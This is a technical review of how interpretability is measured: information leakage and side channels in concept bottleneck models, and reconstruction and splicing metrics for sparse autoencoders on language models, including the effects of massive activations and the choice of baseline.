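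Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that leakage defeats the purpose of these models. They define it with mutual information. A concept leaks if its learned value provides more information than its true value does about the label or about another concept. By this definition, a hard bottleneck can't leak if its label predictor trains only on true concepts.

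Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the whole body, which none of the concepts describe. The model may learn to encode signs of the spread in its tumour grade value. A doctor reading the concepts then wouldn't see the real reason for the recommendation. If she corrects the tumour grade, she may also erase that information and change the treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with the grade.

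Parisini and colleagues report that their leakage measures strongly predict how well models respond to such corrections. The main causes of leakage they identify include an incomplete set of concepts, weak training on the concepts, and concept representations that can hold too much information. They conclude that concept embedding models favour accuracy over interpretability.

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the unnamed part of the representation must hold any information in the image about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. Second, the information about each concept must be in the part that a user overwrites when correcting that concept, so that a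 correction changes the concept without affecting the rest.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model if it still gets the label wrong when every concept is set to its true value. The model with 500 unnamed units and 73.31% accuracy was trained this way. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939.

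He also compared which inputs had the largest weights for each species in the two models. The models shared an average of 4.31 of the top five. Two bottleneck models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and without the additional training term the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that the named concepts matter in the larger model, but the comparison covers only five of the 522 weights for each species. Many small weights on the unnamed units could still determine the prediction. The two accuracies imply that the larger model is right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the bottleneck is wrong, and the concepts probably can't explain most of those successes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and would be wrong more often.

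He also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. His proof covers only the first condition for benign leakage. For the second, he relies on the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions, and that keeping each concept where users correct it is simpler.

The two papers have different requirements for a model. The doctor in the biopsy example needs to see the reasons for a recommendation, so a hidden signal is a problem for her even if it improves accuracy. A user who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections may prefer the leaky model. In either case, the leaky model's accuracy is poor evidence about the list of concepts, because it includes any accuracy gained from the leak.

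### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra compare a side-channel model with itself, by running the same trained network in two modes. In default mode, it computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

where x is the input, c the concepts, z the side channel and y the label, and the sum runs over all possible values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, p(z) takes the place of p(z | x), which switches the side channel off. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes agree. They also round the concepts to yes or no, so that leakage through the concepts doesn't confuse the result.

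SIS is an estimate from a test set, and the inequality they use for its margin of error gives about 4.3 percentage points either way for 1,000 inputs at 95% confidence. (Their own worked example gives two points, which is too narrow.)

The experiments tested five designs on two tasks. The first used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair or a beard, which are not enough to determine the label. In the second, MNIST-Addition, the model is given images of two handwritten digits and has to predict their sum. The concepts are the digits, which are enough to determine the sum.

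Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both tasks. They relied heavily on the side channel even for adding digits, where a label predictor with several layers could have computed the answer from the concepts. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes, such models reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel.

The penalty didn't help models with a very simple label predictor, such as a single linear layer. On MNIST-Addition, the accurate ones depended fully on the side channel, and those that didn't use it were inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with the XOR of two concepts, which is true if exactly one of them is true. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear layer can't compute it from them. The network can compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" in its side channel, and the linear layer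 then adds the two. Accuracy therefore collapses when the side channel is switched off, even though no concept is missing.

Ordinary accuracy reveals little about how much a model relies on its side channel, as two CelebA models with linear label predictors show. The model trained without the penalty reached 84.94% accuracy, and the one trained with it reached 84.75%. In the first model, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed units of the side channel, while in the second, the large weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair.

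The difference in accuracy between the two modes is also not the same as SIS, because two equally accurate modes can be wrong on different inputs.

Debot and Marra base their objection to Havasi and colleagues' information completeness score on a small example. In it, the label predictor is a linear layer that gives every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single side-channel neuron. The concepts contain everything relevant to the label, so anyone who knew them could work out the neuron's value.

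Computing information completeness involves replacing the neuron's value with an estimate based on the concepts. Here a good estimate is always correct, so the loss doesn't change and the score is 1. But every prediction goes through the neuron, and inspecting the layer's weights reveals nothing about how the concepts affect the label.

SIS does react to this. In bottleneck mode the neuron has the same value for every input, so the model gives every input the same label. If there are two labels and the model normally predicts each half the time, the two modes agree on half the inputs and SIS is 0.5, which is still high for a model that ignores its concepts. With 200 equally common labels, the same behaviour would give an SIS of 0.005, because SIS is not corrected for chance agreement.

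Havasi and colleagues' score is meant to measure how much information the concepts contain. In the counterexample, 1 is the correct score because a different model with the same concepts and no side channel could be just as accurate. The counterexample is still a fair objection if one wants to know how a particular model reaches its predictions.

### Correcting the concepts

Users can also test a side channel by correcting the concepts and checking whether the prediction improves. In most designs, the side channel keeps its old value after a correction, so it may still favor the old prediction. Res-SCBM is designed to avoid this by modeling the concepts and the side channel with a joint normal distribution, which captures how they vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model shifts the side-channel variables that tend to vary with it. Marcou and colleagues also train the model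 to predict the right label when every concept has its true value, following Espinosa Zarlenga's paper.

As a stress test, the researchers enlarged the side channel from 20 variables to 500 on CUB-Incomplete and trained the model with and without this additional objective. Without it, the model with 20 variables still responded to corrections, but the accuracy of the model with 500 stayed almost the same as the researchers corrected more of the 22 concepts. With the objective, both sizes improved strongly when concepts were corrected. All versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so a user who checked only those predictions would not have noticed that one model barely used them.

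With all 22 concepts corrected, the standard Res-SCBM was more than 90% accurate, compared with 64.77% for the black box and 84.91% for the classifier that uses only true concepts. These corrections come from the same species-level annotations as before, so they narrow the answer to one or a few species even without the side channel. The result shows that the model can combine highly informative concept values with information from the photograph.

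Responding well to corrections doesn't show that a model depends mainly on its concepts when nobody corrects them. Before any corrections, Res-SCBM was right 68.20% of the time and the hard bottleneck 47.87%, and most of that difference probably comes from the side channel. Debot and Marra also argue that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries much of the information it uses.

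## How are unexplained variance and recovered loss computed for a sparse autoencoder?

The fraction of variance unexplained compares a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with the original activation vector. The loss gap, loss recovered and KL divergence compare the language model's predictions with and without the reconstruction spliced in. Debot and Marra similarly compare a network with itself when they switch off a side channel.

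### The error in the activation vector

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over tokens. The squared length ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. A perfect copy gives 0, always predicting the mean gives 1, and a worse reconstruction gives a value above 1. Many papers report "variance explained" instead, which is 1 − FVU.

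Suppose the activation vectors have only two coordinates, and that (8, 1), (8, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally common. The mean is (5, 0). Each vector is 3 away from it in the first coordinate and 1 away in the second, so the denominator of the FVU is 9 + 1 = 10. Autoencoder A reproduces the first coordinate but always sets the second to 0. Its squared error is 1 on every vector, so its FVU is 0.1. Autoencoder B reproduces the second coordinate but pulls the first towards the mean, giving 7 instead of 8 and 3 instead of 2. Its squared error is also 1, so it has the same FVU, even though A loses the second coordinate completely and B's error could be corrected by multiplying the first coordinate's distance from the mean by 1.5.

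Papers differ in how they normalise the error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) also divides by the error of predicting the mean, but first centres each activation vector on the average of its own coordinates and scales it to length 1, so a token with an unusually long vector counts no more than any other. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a relative error, ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖, which is not squared and doesn't subtract the mean. For the two autoencoders in the example, the average relative error is about 0.29, although the FVU is 0.1.

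### Splicing, step by step

Splicing takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a text up to the chosen site, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and take the activation vector x for every token.
2. Pass each x through the autoencoder to get x̂.
3. Put x̂ in place of x and run the remaining layers with their weights frozen.
4. Record the cross-entropy of the resulting predictions.

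The loss gap, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost, is the model's cross-entropy with the autoencoder spliced in minus the untouched model's cross-entropy on the same text. For an autoencoder on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.510 to 2.625 nats per token, a gap of 0.115. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token therefore fell by about 11%, since e^−0.115 is about 0.89.

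In the two-coordinate example, suppose that the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate. It answers "yes" with certainty if that coordinate is positive and "no" with certainty if it is negative, and these answers are always right. If the coordinate is 0, the model gives each answer a probability of one half. Splicing in the autoencoder that drops the second coordinate then raises the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while splicing in the other autoencoder leaves the loss unchanged, even though both have the same FVU.

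Loss recovered puts the loss gap on a scale. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take the measure from Bricken and colleagues and write it as

loss recovered = 1 − (CE(autoencoder) − CE(original)) / (CE(zero) − CE(original))

where CE is the cross-entropy with the given replacement at the site, and "zero" means that every activation vector there is set to zero. Zeros are the floor and the original model is the ceiling, but the score can also be negative. Mendoza-Smith found this for a standard autoencoder on the last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, where the reconstruction did more damage than zeros.

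Dividing by the loss increase from zeroing the activations accounts for how much the site matters. A gap of 0.1 nats is a poor result at a site where zeroing raises the loss by only 0.2 nats. But the scale can make large differences look small. If zeroing Qwen's activations raised the loss by 10 nats (an invented figure), a gap of 0.115 nats would give a score of 98.8%, and cutting the gap nearly in half, to 0.065, would raise the score only to 99.4%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even very poor explanations score well.

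The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where P(v) is the original model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the spliced model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers average this over positions in the text. Suppose that the correct token has a probability of 0.2 in both models, but the original gives 0.6 to token A and 0.2 to token B, while the spliced model does the reverse. The loss gap at this position is 0. The KL is 0.6 ln 3 − 0.2 ln 3, or about 0.44 nats, because the spliced model would usually write something else.

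KL also can't be negative, so changes at different positions never cancel, as they can in the loss gap when an improvement at one token offsets a worse prediction at another. But KL penalizes every departure from the original model, even one that corrects a mistake, while the loss gap shows whether the prediction got better or worse. The two measures agree on average if the text is sampled from the original model, but they can differ on text written by people. In sampled text, token v comes next with probability P(v), so the expected gap is Σ P(v)(ln P(v) − ln Q(v)), which is the formula for KL.

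FVU detects errors that neither splicing measure can. If the later layers don't use some direction on the test text, an error in that direction leaves the predictions unchanged but still raises FVU. The error may not matter, or it may matter a great deal on a kind of text that the test didn't include.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan call these massive activations. Early layers write them into the residual stream, where they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that later layers attend to heavily regardless of the text's content. Because the values are so large, most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), which accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied.

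An autoencoder can then get a very low FVU by reproducing one direction. If the first coordinate in the two-coordinate example lies 30 above or below its mean instead of 3, the denominator becomes 900 + 1, and the autoencoder that drops the second coordinate has an FVU of 1/901, or about 0.001. By this measure it explains 99.9% of the variance, but it has still dropped the only coordinate the model used.

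To measure the error in the remaining directions, Delisle and Tan remove the PC1 component from both the numerator and the denominator of FVU, and call the result content FVU. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) · content FVU

The autoencoders they trained reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to 0 and content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times the ordinary FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, so the factor is about 890. An autoencoder that explains 99.96% of the total variance leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

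They propose fixing this by bypassing PC1. They subtract each vector's PC1 component, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add the exact component back before splicing. The table shows results for the residual stream after the middle layer, with 64 active latents per token. The loss gap is in nats per token.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Loss gap | Loss gap with bypass |
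|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

FVU predicts the loss gap poorly across these models. Gemma-2-9B has 180 times the FVU of Qwen, but its loss gap is smaller. Content FVU removes the worst distortion but doesn't rank the models by loss gap either. Llama and Pythia-6.9B have similar content errors, but Pythia's loss gap is more than twice Llama's.

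Bypassing PC1 reduces the loss gap by 44% in Qwen but by only 5% in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant. The bypass helps partly because, on tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, a standard autoencoder uses about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild PC1, which leaves almost none for the rest of the vector. In Qwen these tokens make up 1.9% of the text but account for two thirds of the reduction in content error. The bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but this doesn't explain the improvement in Qwen, because the reconstruction kept 99.4% of its gain with 63 latents instead of 64.

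In several models, the loss gap fell by more than the error did. For Pythia-6.9B, content FVU fell by 1.9% and the loss gap by 10.6%. Later tokens attend so strongly to the sinks that errors there probably raise the loss more than errors elsewhere, but Delisle and Tan don't test this. They also measured the loss gaps with only one autoencoder per model and 256 short sequences, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

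A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, can rebuild PC1 from one latent that points along it or from several tilted latents whose sideways parts cancel. Both give the same reconstruction, so each training run produces a different set of latents. If one of the tilted latents is removed, the sideways parts of the others no longer cancel, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed latent look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

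Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler fix that is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the massive activations occur mainly at that token, this reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%. Normalising each vector, as Gao and colleagues do, also works. For one of their GPT-2 autoencoders, content FVU is 10.9 times the ordinary FVU on the original vectors, but only 1.03 times on the normalised ones.

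### Why errors of equal size do unequal damage

FVU also ignores the direction of an error. Gurnee (2024) tested how much direction matters on 2 million tokens of text, using autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token, Gurnee replaced the activation vector with a random point as far from it as the autoencoder's reconstruction was. Depending on the layer, substituting the reconstruction raised KL by 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random point, and raised cross-entropy by 2 to 4 times as much. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises the result by calling the reconstruction errors "pathological".

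An autoencoder might make the same mistake at every token, so its errors could add up in a way that independent random errors don't. Gurnee therefore repeated the test with only one token replaced. The overall damage was smaller, but the autoencoder's error still raised KL at that token more than twice as much as a random error did. The results varied widely by token, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a random error of the same size and others far more. For autoencoders on the output of attention layers, the error raised KL only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as a random one.

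Gurnee also ruled out shrinkage, the best-known flaw of autoencoders trained with a penalty on their activations, as the reason the reconstruction does more harm than a random error. The random error still does less harm when it also matches the shortened length of the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with a single latent that should have the value 1. If the penalty has a weight of 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the latent comes out at half its proper strength even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. Shrinkage still does some harm, since Gao and colleagues improved both the reconstruction and the loss by keeping the same latents active in such autoencoders and adjusting only their values.

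Gurnee did not determine the cause. One plausible explanation is that a random error affects the model's output less because it spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, including many that later layers hardly use on a given token. The autoencoder's error consists partly of real features that the autoencoder missed, so it is more likely to fall on directions that the model does use.

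Later work supports the view that the errors are systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear prediction from the original activation vector captures about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same passages of text poorly as smaller ones do. They propose that the autoencoder introduces some of the error, rather than all of it coming from features it has yet to learn, because the part a linear prediction can't capture contains fewer unlearned features and new autoencoders trained on this part do worse. If this is right, a larger dictionary would reduce the error from unlearned features but leave much of the error the autoencoder introduces.

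### A power law with conditions

Within a single family of autoencoders, reconstruction error can predict the loss gap well. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, spliced them in and compared the two measures. They found a clean power law,

loss gap ≈ a · (normalised error)^b

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. They found a similar law for KL. Under a power law, reducing the error by the same factor always reduces the loss gap by the same factor. If halving the error cut the gap to 40% of its value, for example, halving the error again would cut it to 16%.

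The law holds only when the number of active latents is fixed and only the dictionary size changes. It also depends on how the autoencoder chooses its latents. At 128 active latents, TopK autoencoders had a lower loss than other designs with the same reconstruction error, so a curve fitted to one design can't be used to find the loss gap of another.

The law no longer holds if the number of active latents is changed after training. Gao and colleagues took autoencoders trained to use k latents and let them use more. The reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse, but the effect on the loss was milder. Presumably, some of the error from the extra latents was in directions that the later layers don't use much.

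So a falling reconstruction error is good evidence of a falling loss gap when someone tunes one design at a fixed sparsity, but weak evidence when comparing designs, sparsity levels or language models, which are the comparisons readers are likely to make from published tables. Gao and colleagues don't treat either number as the goal. They prefer to report how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss, which for their largest GPT-4 autoencoder is 10% of GPT-4's. They also test whether the latents correspond to known features.

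### Preserving what a readout can recover

If many reconstructions have the same error, training could favour the ones that keep useful information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for linear readouts, linear models that predict a property of the text from the activation vector. The method fits one readout to the original vectors and another to the reconstructions, then measures how much their predictions differ. Training minimises this difference along with the usual squared error. By default, the readouts have random targets, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter.

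Deshpande uses a two-dimensional example to show that squared error isn't enough to judge a reconstruction. Two reconstructions have the same squared error of 0.25 and the same number of active latents. One distorts a readout of the first coordinate by 0.037 and leaves a readout of the second unchanged, and the other does the reverse. Which is better depends on the property you want to read.

Squared error is still needed, though. If you rotated all the reconstructed vectors in the same way, newly fitted readouts would make exactly the same predictions as before. But the language model's later layers can't be refitted, so they couldn't process the rotated vectors correctly.

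Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small's activations after block 8, with about 32 active latents per token. Only one autoencoder in each pair had the additional objective. The objective reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4%, but reconstruction error by at most 0.3%. When spliced into the model on ordinary web text, the autoencoders trained with the objective also had 1.0–2.6% lower KL divergence.

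However, they did worse on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the ordinary autoencoders in all three pairs. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, but it is a clear case of average KL improving while performance on a particular task got worse.

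### Values reported in 2025 and 2026

Mendoza-Smith reports relative error and loss recovered for the same autoencoders, so the two measures can be compared directly. The table shows his results for standard autoencoders on the residual stream. Each has 64 active latents per token and a dictionary eight times as large as the activation vector.

| Model | Layer | Relative error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
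| Pythia-70M | 3 | 0.342 | 94.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.332 | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.489 | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 0.591 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 0.568 | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 0.499 | 95.8% |

Layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B has the highest loss recovered, and its typical error is almost half as long as the activation vector. The two Pythia models have much smaller errors but recover less of the loss.

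The mismatch is larger for the paper's main subject, compressed autoencoders, in which each dictionary direction may use only a few coordinates of the activation vector. With seven coordinates per direction, the relative error at layer 12 is 0.764 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.757 for Llama-3.2-1B, but loss recovered is 82.8% for Qwen and 60.8% for Llama.

These autoencoders are small by current standards. Mendoza-Smith trained each autoencoder on 200,000 tokens, and Delisle and Tan used 5 million, while Gao and colleagues trained their largest on 40 billion. The values illustrate how the metrics behave, but larger training runs may produce considerably better ones.

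Delisle and Tan tested a sample of public autoencoders and found that the median content FVU was 2.1 times the ordinary FVU in Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 collection for the Gemma models. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the two were within about 5% of each other. In Qwen Scope (2026), the ratio was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 in the layers where Delisle and Tan filtered out the tokens with extremely long vectors, roughly 0.8% of the total. Qwen Scope's developers had removed such tokens during training, so the autoencoders never learned to reconstruct them. Two users could report very different FVUs for the same autoencoder if only one of them filters out these tokens.

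SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) is a benchmark suite that measures reconstruction quality and how well the latents detect concepts, separate one concept from another, and match written descriptions. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, better reconstruction at a given number of active latents doesn't reliably improve the other scores.

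## Which baseline does each number assume, and how much does it matter?

The same explanation can score 0.96 or 0, depending on the floor. The table lists the floor and ceiling of each number introduced so far.

| Number | Floor (scored as 0) | Ceiling (scored as 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | Accuracy of random guessing | Accuracy of the full model |
| Completeness as plain accuracy | No correct answers | Only correct answers |
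| Information completeness score | Label entropy: the loss when guessing from label frequencies alone | Loss with concepts and input together |
| Sidechannel Independence Score | No floor for chance; 0 means the two modes never agree | The two modes always agree |
| Variance explained (1 − FVU) | Error of always predicting the mean activation | Perfect copy of the activation |
| Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss with the activation set to zero | Loss of the original model |
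| Loss recovered, mean baseline | Loss with the activation set to its mean | Loss of the original model |
| Concept-only accuracy gap | None | None; a gap of 0 means no accuracy lost |
| Loss gap and KL divergence | None | None; 0 means no measured change |

### When one answer is much more common

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" in 95% of cases, and a classifier is right 97% of the time. An explanation that ignores the input and always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. If the baseline is a coin toss, the explanation's completeness is (95 − 50) / (97 − 50), or 0.957. If the baseline is always giving the most common answer, its completeness is 0. If the baseline is guessing at random but saying "no" 95% of the time, the baseline is right in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, and the explanation's completeness is 0.69.

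Yeh and colleagues define the floor as the accuracy of random prediction, which fits at least the first and third versions. But they also write that the floor is meant to make the lowest possible score 0, and here only the second version does that. The best g is always at least as accurate as the constant guess, because g can ignore the concepts and make the later layers output "no".

All three floors are the same when the classes are equally common. They differ most for inputs with many labels, where Yeh and colleagues average the accuracy over separate yes-or-no questions. If a photograph shows three of 80 possible objects, answering "no" every time is right for 77, or 96%.

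The stricter majority floor makes the score more sensitive to measurement error. In the example, concepts that reach 96% accuracy score 0.98 with the coin-toss floor and 0.5 with the majority floor. With the majority floor, the denominator is only two percentage points, so an error of half a point in measuring the concepts' accuracy changes the score by 0.25.

The information completeness score already takes label frequencies into account. The label entropy in this example is about 0.199 nats, which equals the loss of a predictor that always gives "no" a probability of 95%, so this constant guess scores 0. The Sidechannel Independence Score does not adjust for chance, so a model that ignores its concepts could score as high as 0.95 here.

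*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes another ratio for side-channel models, which divides the importance of the concepts by the combined importance of the concepts and the side channel. It measures importance with SAGE values, which apply the Shapley value to a model's inputs. If the concepts and the side channel contain the same information and either alone would be enough, the information completeness score is 1. But the Shapley value splits the credit equally, so this ratio would be 0.5.

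### How low zeros put the floor

In a second example, a language model has a loss of 2 nats. Splicing in an autoencoder raises the loss to 3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 13, so loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. If the baseline is instead a predictor that knows only how common each word is, with a loss of 7 nats, the score falls to 1 − 1/5, or 0.80, even though the autoencoder still adds 1 nat of loss. With the zero-activation baseline, the word-frequency predictor would itself score 0.55 without using any context.

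Zeroing activations can set a much worse baseline than this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues publish the losses they used to compute their scores for Gemma-7B, a Google language model. Its original loss on their text was 2.54 nats. Zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to 16.15 nats at layer 6, 30.36 at layer 13, 19.59 at layer 20 and 12.45 at layer 27, the last layer. The loss at layer 27 is about what the model would get by giving each of its roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability (ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45 nats).

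At the last layer, zeroing does about as much damage as replacing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over tokens. At layer 13 it does far more, because the model gives high probabilities to the wrong tokens. Zeroing removes what the earlier layers computed about the text. It also gives the later layers an input unlike those they processed in training, and nothing ensures that the resulting predictions are close to uniform.

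With the layer 13 floor, a uniform guess would score 64%, and the word-frequency predictor from the example would score 84%. One of the autoencoders at this layer scored 96.8%, with a loss gap of 0.90 nats. The same autoencoder would score 91% if the floor were the loss of a uniform guess, and 80% if the floor were 7 nats.

### The same percentage at different sites

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Zeroing activations at most sites inside a layer does much less damage than zeroing the residual stream, because the stream still carries the outputs of other components past that point.

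The table compares three sites at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, using Rajamanoharan and colleagues' losses for autoencoders with about 30 active latents per token. The last column shows the loss gap that would give a score of 90% at each site. All losses are in nats.

| Site | Loss increase from zeroing | Loss gap | Loss recovered | Gap at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.82 | 0.106 | 99.6% | 2.78 |
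| MLP output | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76.4% | 0.0045 |
| Attention output | 0.014 | 0.005 | 63.8% | 0.0014 |

The residual-stream autoencoder has the highest score, but it raises the loss about 20 times as much as the attention autoencoder does. At the residual stream, a score of 90% would mean that the model's loss had more than doubled, while at the other two sites it would mean that the loss had barely changed. The percentages measure how much of a site's contribution each autoencoder preserves, so they can't be used to tell which one damages the model least.

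When the denominator is this small, tiny differences in loss also change the score a lot. At the attention site, the autoencoder with 13 active latents scored 76.6% and the one with 28 scored 63.8%, although their losses differed by only 0.0018 nats.

The type of site isn't enough to predict the scale either. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 27 raised the loss by 23.6 nats, about 500 times as much as at layer 13. Because of that large baseline, one autoencoder at layer 27 scored 94.1% despite a loss gap of 1.38 nats.

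### Which mean?

The usual alternative to zeros is mean ablation, which replaces every activation vector with the average vector. This also removes information about the particular text, but keeps the part of the activation that is the same everywhere, which later layers may depend on.

One of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' weakest autoencoders suggests how much this constant part can matter. Trained on the layer 6 MLP output, it averaged 0.2 active latents per token, so it output the same constant vector for at least 80% of tokens. It recovered 42% of the loss relative to zeros. A much better autoencoder at that site recovered 89%, but it would score 81% if the nearly constant autoencoder were the baseline.

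A mean baseline can also make the score meaningless. At the attention output of layer 27, an autoencoder with almost no active latents scored 121%, because splicing it in reduced the loss from 2.54 to 2.43 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and that replacing this activation with its mean improved the predictions. A mean baseline would therefore have had a lower loss than the original model, the reverse of what the score assumes.

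A mean also has to be computed from some set of data, and the choice affects the result. Let μ be the mean activation on the test data and m the mean that a researcher uses as the baseline. The denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained is then

E‖x − m‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − m‖²

so a mean from a different kind of text always makes the denominator larger. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the mean was (5, 0), the denominator 10 and the FVU 0.1. If m came from another text collection and was (1, 0), the denominator would be 10 + 16 = 26 and the FVU would fall to 0.038. The autoencoder would seem better only because the baseline had become worse.

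For mean ablation, the loss at the floor depends on the data used to compute the mean. It may also depend on whether the mean includes the few tokens with massive activations. Some papers specify this data. Delisle and Tan use the training mean for FVU, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean of the training activations in evaluation and ablations too.

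The Sidechannel Independence Score raises the same issue, although it has no floor. Debot and Marra average the side channel over the training data but also offer a learned replacement, which can change the predictions and therefore the score for the same model.

### Why the zero baseline persisted

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their paper on the Alignment Forum in April 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI doubted that recovering 90% of the loss meant much, because zeroing is so destructive. He suggested measuring the loss in equivalent training compute instead.

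Two of the paper's authors largely agreed with him. Neel Nanda called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Arthur Conmy didn't think zeros were a great baseline either, but he said the main reason for using them was continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. He added that zeros were a little easier to explain, because with a mean you also have to say where it was calculated.

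Nanda added that the choice didn't matter for this paper, which compared two kinds of autoencoder, because changing the baseline only rescales the results. This is correct for autoencoders at the same site of the same model, tested on the same text. Their scores share a denominator, so changing the baseline can't change their order, as long as the new baseline performs worse than the original model. It can change the order of autoencoders from different sites, layers or models.

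Conmy's solution was to publish all the losses in a revised version of the paper, so that readers could scale them as they wished. Anyone with the original and spliced losses can calculate the score for any floor whose loss they know.

The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes a scale based on mean ablation. Its "performance hit" is the loss gap divided by the loss increase from mean ablation, so 0 means the loss matches the original model's and 1 means it is no better than with mean ablation. The post recommends plotting the performance hit against sparsity and fitting a Hill curve, which starts at 0 and levels off at 1.

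A mean baseline suits this curve because an autoencoder with no active latents outputs a constant vector, which should raise the loss about as much as the mean does. With a zero baseline, the curve might level off well below 1. For example, the nearly constant autoencoder at layer 6 would raise the loss only 58% as much as zeros do.

### What recent papers and libraries report

Zeros are still a common baseline. *SAEBench* (2025) and Mendoza-Smith both use them for loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026) does too, but it also reports explained variance, which is measured against the mean activation. The same autoencoder therefore gets two percentages in that paper, each with a different baseline.

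*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes its cross-entropy loss score as ranging from 0 to 1. With a zero baseline, a score can go above 1 or below 0, as the 121% score and Mendoza-Smith's negative score show. Delisle and Tan avoid the issue by reporting the loss gap in nats.

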